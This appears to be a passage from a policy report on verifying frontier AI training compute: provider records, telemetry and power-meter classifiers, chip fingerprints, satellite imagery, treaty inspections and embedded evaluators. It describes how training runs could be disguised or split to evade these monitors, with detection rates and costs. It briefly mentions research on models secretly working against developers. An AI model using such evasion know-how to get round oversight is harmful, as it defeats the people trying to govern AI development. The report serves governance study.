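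*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for providers, who would protect the models and hardware on their sites, keep records, verify what customers report and sometimes enforce the rules. To verify a report, a provider would establish who the customer is, classify the customer's work as training or something else, and add up the computation. For the Astra run, Oracle might have confirmed that the customer was OpenAI, that the job was training, and that its size matched what OpenAI told a regulator.

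Identity checks work about as well with five suppliers as with one, because each supplier can check the same customer separately. Adding up the customer's total computation is much harder to split among suppliers, because each sees only its own share.

### What a provider's records can show

Providers keep most of the necessary data already, for billing and maintenance.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
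|---|---|---|
| Bills and reservations | Who pays, and for how many chip-hours | Whether the chips were busy, and with what |
| Power readings | How hard the chips worked, and whether they rose and fell together | How much of the work was useful |
| Network counters | Which servers worked together, and how much data they exchanged | The contents, if the customer encrypts them |
| Readings from the chips | Memory use, temperature and how busy each chip was | Which model the work belonged to |

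A bill alone gives only an upper limit on a customer's training compute. A customer that reserves 40,000 GB200-class chips for 30 days could do at most 2.6×10^26 FLOP, or about 10^26 at 40% utilization. But if the chips were used all month to answer users' requests, none of that was training. A provider therefore has to distinguish training from inference before it can use chip-hours to estimate training compute.

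### Telling training from inference

When a model answers a request, data passes through it in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then a weight update. Memory speed limits the update, so a chip draws less power during it. In a large run, thousands of chips go through these phases together. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a facility's power use can fall from near its maximum toward 20–25% within seconds when many of its chips go idle, whereas power use during inference varies at random.

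Three recent studies tested whether a monitor could use these differences. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a program to recognize training. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and improved the program to catch them.

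These readings come through software, so an operator that controls the machine could forge them or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 GPU. They found that the weight update was the most recognizable part of training.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) moved the sensor to the power supply of a whole simulated facility. In the simulation, training steps repeat about once a second, so the power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Slow chips and temperature changes make the rhythm drift, and the researchers tracked it with a method borrowed from sonar.

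| Study | Sensor | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.2% of runs classified correctly | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cable | 97% classified correctly | 48–88%; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a facility | At least 96% of training detected | As little as 27% in five minutes; at least 87% over a day |

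Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms when most jobs are not training. In tests where no jobs were disguised, Rahman and Tajdari missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs and 50 of them were training, it would catch about 49 of those and wrongly flag about 29 others. More than a third of its alarms would be false, which is tolerable if an alarm leads to a question but not if it leads to an automatic shutdown.

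Disguising training slows it down or requires more computing. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect trained only a small set of added weights and mixed this training with inference, so it would be a poor way to hide the pre-training of a new model. To evade the facility meter, an operator had to vary the amount of work in each step so much that small models needed 93–267% more computing to learn equally well. If the same increase applied to a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, which costs roughly $820 million at Oracle's estimated rate, hiding the run would cost another $760 million to $2.2 billion.

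None of the studies tested a real cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight GPUs. In the facility simulation, one job took 90% of the AI power behind the meter, whereas Astra's run used about a quarter of the chips now at Abilene. Inspectors might therefore need a meter for each hall instead of one for the campus. The simulated search covered cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, and inspectors would have to widen it for a run with ten-second steps. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that their method detects a regular schedule, so other work with a similar rhythm would trigger it.

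Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for these classifiers than training disguised as inference, because generating the model's attempts at tasks really is inference. At INTELLECT-2's four-to-one ratio of inference to training, a perfect classifier would label only 3×10^25 of a run's 1.5×10^26 operations as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may become unreliable as training and inference grow more alike. A legal threshold that counts all computing that contributes to a model, like the EU's, already covers more than these classifiers measure.

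### Leased campuses and divided runs

If a developer leases a whole campus and runs its own servers, as OpenAI may in Ohio, there is no cloud provider to keep records. A regulator could require the developer to send readings from its chips, but the developer would control the software that produces them. Rahman and Tajdari's method would then work only if the hardware itself prevented tampering. A power meter outside the developer's control would avoid this problem, and it might work better at such a campus than in a shared datacenter because no other customers' jobs would affect its readings.

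Seferis and Fist (2025), as summarized by Rahman and Tajdari, think that authorities can detect a training run split among several providers if each host can reliably recognize training on its own chips. The authorities would still have to combine the results. For example, every host could report each customer's training above a low threshold to a public agency, which would add up the figures by customer. The hosts, which compete, would not need to see each other's data.

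In the earlier example of a run divided equally among three hosts, the agency would see a total of 1.5×10^26 FLOP and could ask the developer which models the work belonged to. If one host were in a country outside the scheme, the agency would see only 10^26 FLOP, which doesn't exceed a threshold of 10^26. Each extra supplier adds a possible gap in this kind of oversight, and a supplier that doesn't report can matter more than one that reports inaccurately.

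### Chips that record their own work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed moving the record from the host to the chip. The scheme works roughly like this:

1. From time to time, each chip stores a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint identifies the weights without revealing them.
2. The developer keeps a full account of each training run, including the data, the code and regular checkpoints.
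3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which declared run each fingerprint came from.
5. The inspectors repeat a short piece of that run, starting from a checkpoint, to confirm that it produces those weights.

A fingerprint that matches no declared run is evidence of hidden training. The fifth step is difficult because, due to rounding, repeating the work on the same kind of chip may not give exactly the same numbers. Inspectors have to allow for small differences and still reject a false account.

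The inspectors don't need to examine many chips. Suppose a hidden run uses 1% of all declared chips, and each of those chips has stored at least one fingerprint from it. If the inspectors choose 459 chips at random, the chance that none of them was involved is 0.99^459, or just under 1%. If the run used 10% of the chips, 44 would be enough. These numbers don't depend on how many companies own the chips or how many sites they are at, as long as the inspectors choose from a complete list. More suppliers would add travel and paperwork, but the inspectors could not sample chips from a supplier whose chips are not on the list.

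Later designs would have chips sign a record of their work with a built-in key, so that nobody could alter it afterwards. An inspector could then add up signed records from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon without trusting any of them. Each record would have to identify the run as well as the number of operations, or the total would mix several models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a design called FlexHEG could in principle prove that chips did not perform certain operations, but it is at an early stage. Petrie (2025) proposed chips that need a renewable license to keep working, mainly to enforce export controls.

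These schemes depend on chipmakers more than on cloud providers. A company that trains only on Nvidia GPUs needs one manufacturer to build in the logging. Anthropic uses chips from four companies, and two of those, Google and Amazon, also host its work and compete with it. All four designs would have to produce compatible records, and outsiders would have to test each for weaknesses. Millions of chips are already in use, and replacing them will take years.

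### Satellite images and permits

Anyone can look for large datacenters without the owner's cooperation. Epoch AI builds its datacenter database from satellite images, permits and companies' announcements. Cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating a site's power, because nearly all the electricity a datacenter uses turns into heat. If an image showed 200 cooling units that could each remove 1.25 megawatts of heat, the site could use about 250 megawatts, enough for 100,000 chips at Abilene's average of 2.5 kilowatts per chip. Permits for generators and grid connections provide a second estimate of the site's power.

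The method measures what a site could support, but it can't show whether the owner has installed all the chips, who rents them or what they compute. Images of Abilene, for example, couldn't show that OpenAI trained Astra there. Images are therefore most useful for checking that a list of sites is complete, since chip inspections and reports from hosts require a complete list.

Using several suppliers makes a developer's chips only a little harder to count from images if each supplier has built a large new campus, because an image shows the campus regardless of who owns it. Chips in ordinary datacenters that serve hundreds of customers are much harder to count, and a developer could rent a lot of capacity there for inference and reinforcement learning.

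### Inspection under an international agreement

Countries that agreed to limit training would want to check each other's compliance because none would accept another government's word. Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification for such an agreement. Some rely on security features in the chips, some on separate devices that inspectors attach, and some on interviews and whistleblower protections. An agreement could combine several layers, so that a country would have to defeat all of them at once to cheat undetected.

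Under one possible inspection system, each country would declare its large clusters, and inspectors would compare the list with chip sales and satellite images. They would visit the sites, count the chips and attach meters or network taps that copy a sample of the traffic between chips. Operators would declare each large job, and inspectors would repeat some of that work on machines they trusted to see whether the results matched the copied traffic.

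Inspectors could also slow the links between groups of chips, so that no group could take part in a larger training run. This would be less effective against training methods in which the groups exchange data infrequently. The decoupled version of DiLoCo, one such method, needed only 0.84 gigabits per second to train across eight datacenters, which is less than many sites need to serve ordinary customers.

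Scher and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement that would monitor training runs above a certain size and restrict or prohibit those above a larger one. Inference would remain legal. The agreement would also require clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, or about six GB200-class chips, to be housed in declared and monitored facilities. That threshold would cover nearly every supplier that OpenAI and Anthropic use, including the smallest neoclouds.

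Gathering chips at fewer sites would make inspection cheaper and hidden clusters more suspicious. Developers could still use many suppliers, because several cloud companies could run machines at one monitored campus. Having many suppliers therefore hinders inspectors less than having many sites. But developers spread out partly because no single place has enough power, and moving existing clusters would be slow and expensive. A few large sites would also be easier for an enemy to attack and for a host government to seize.

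### Evaluators inside the developer

An evaluator with access to a developer's own systems can get company-wide figures that no single host has. The best example so far is an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

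METR's project with Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic shared measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts. METR called this access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Using these data, METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup in Anthropic's model improvement. Neither Amazon nor Google could have reached that conclusion from its own share of Anthropic's computing.

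The public saw much less than the evaluators did, because Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the central question.

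METR's access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report still produced a useful correction. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, 2026).

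Anthropic also kept control of what METR could examine. According to Bot Mutiny, the company could decline individual requests, and partway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between improving its models and making them safe, so METR did not verify that split. Anthropic has offered to make the split public. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing, and in it the company promises that outside evaluators will monitor such figures.

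Anthropic has since begun a longer arrangement, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that gives a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it can't publish some information about computing and training because competitors could use it. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks, though Anthropic can still require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes these agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

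### Does the access cover every host?

Evaluators inside a developer can in principle follow its work at every supplier from one place. Anthropic's orchestration layer assigns jobs across all its chips, so its logs should cover Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and the GPUs in Memphis. Adding suppliers would then make little difference to what evaluators can follow. But METR's published description of its data does not mention records from the companies that host Anthropic's computing, and Anthropic has apparently not said whether the new team can ask for them.

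Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises a similar question about whether a company's safety monitors cover everywhere it uses its models. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they secretly work against their developers, wants evaluators to try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific claims (*Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). One such claim could be that a list of training runs is complete.

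Evaluators could check for a hidden training run above 10^26 FLOP by comparing the chip-hours in the developer's logs with those on its suppliers' bills. A developer with about 460,000 GB200-class chips uses a billion chip-hours in 90 days. If 3% of those were missing from the logs, the missing 30 million would be enough for 1.1×10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, so the evaluators would have to account for almost all of the chip-hours to rule out such a run. They should also get the bills directly from the suppliers, since a developer could leave a contract out of its own files. Each additional supplier means another account to check, but also more records that the developer can't change.

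At a campus where the developer runs its own servers, no supplier bills it for chip-hours, so evaluators could instead compare the logs with the number of chips delivered and the electricity used. This is less precise than checking bills, because idle chips also draw power, but it would reveal whether the logs left out an entire building.

### Confidentiality, incentives and evasion

Customers would object that monitoring exposes their secrets. Rahman and Tajdari answer that their readings contain no code, training data or weights. This protects the contents of a run but not its timing or size, which Anthropic fears its suppliers could use against it. A host such as SpaceX already knows how many chips Anthropic rents, and with a classifier, it would also know when a major training run had begun. A better arrangement would send encrypted readings from the chips straight to a regulator, though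 that requires trustworthy hardware.

Providers are also unlikely to be neutral. Oracle needs OpenAI's payments, while SpaceX competes with the customer it would be watching. A legal duty to report fixed measurements would give providers less room for bias than a duty to judge whether a customer is dangerous. A court or public agency could decide whether to stop a training run, and the provider would only carry out the decision. Meters and signed records would make it harder for a provider to underreport to help a customer.

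The same problem affects evaluators, who depend on a developer's goodwill. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could cost it future access, and disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A legal right of access would be more secure than access by invitation, and could extend to the company's cloud and datacenter providers.

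Some methods risk more overreach than others. Satellite images and chip counts reveal little about ordinary customers, but a provider that classifies every job would be watching hospitals and universities as well as frontier developers. Egan and Heim propose a threshold high enough to exclude most ordinary customers. That works for reports to the government, but a provider trying to detect a training run split among several companies would need a lower threshold and more data. Chips that stop working without a license pose a greater danger, because a government could use them to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

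No threshold prevents evasion completely. A developer could use a supplier in a country that requires no reports, rent through another company, or find a method that needs less computing. Supporters can reply that hiding a run only has to be slow, expensive and risky enough to deter most developers. The tests of disguised training support this for a single large cluster. They are less reassuring about reinforcement learning spread over several hosts, where a developer may not have to disguise anything.
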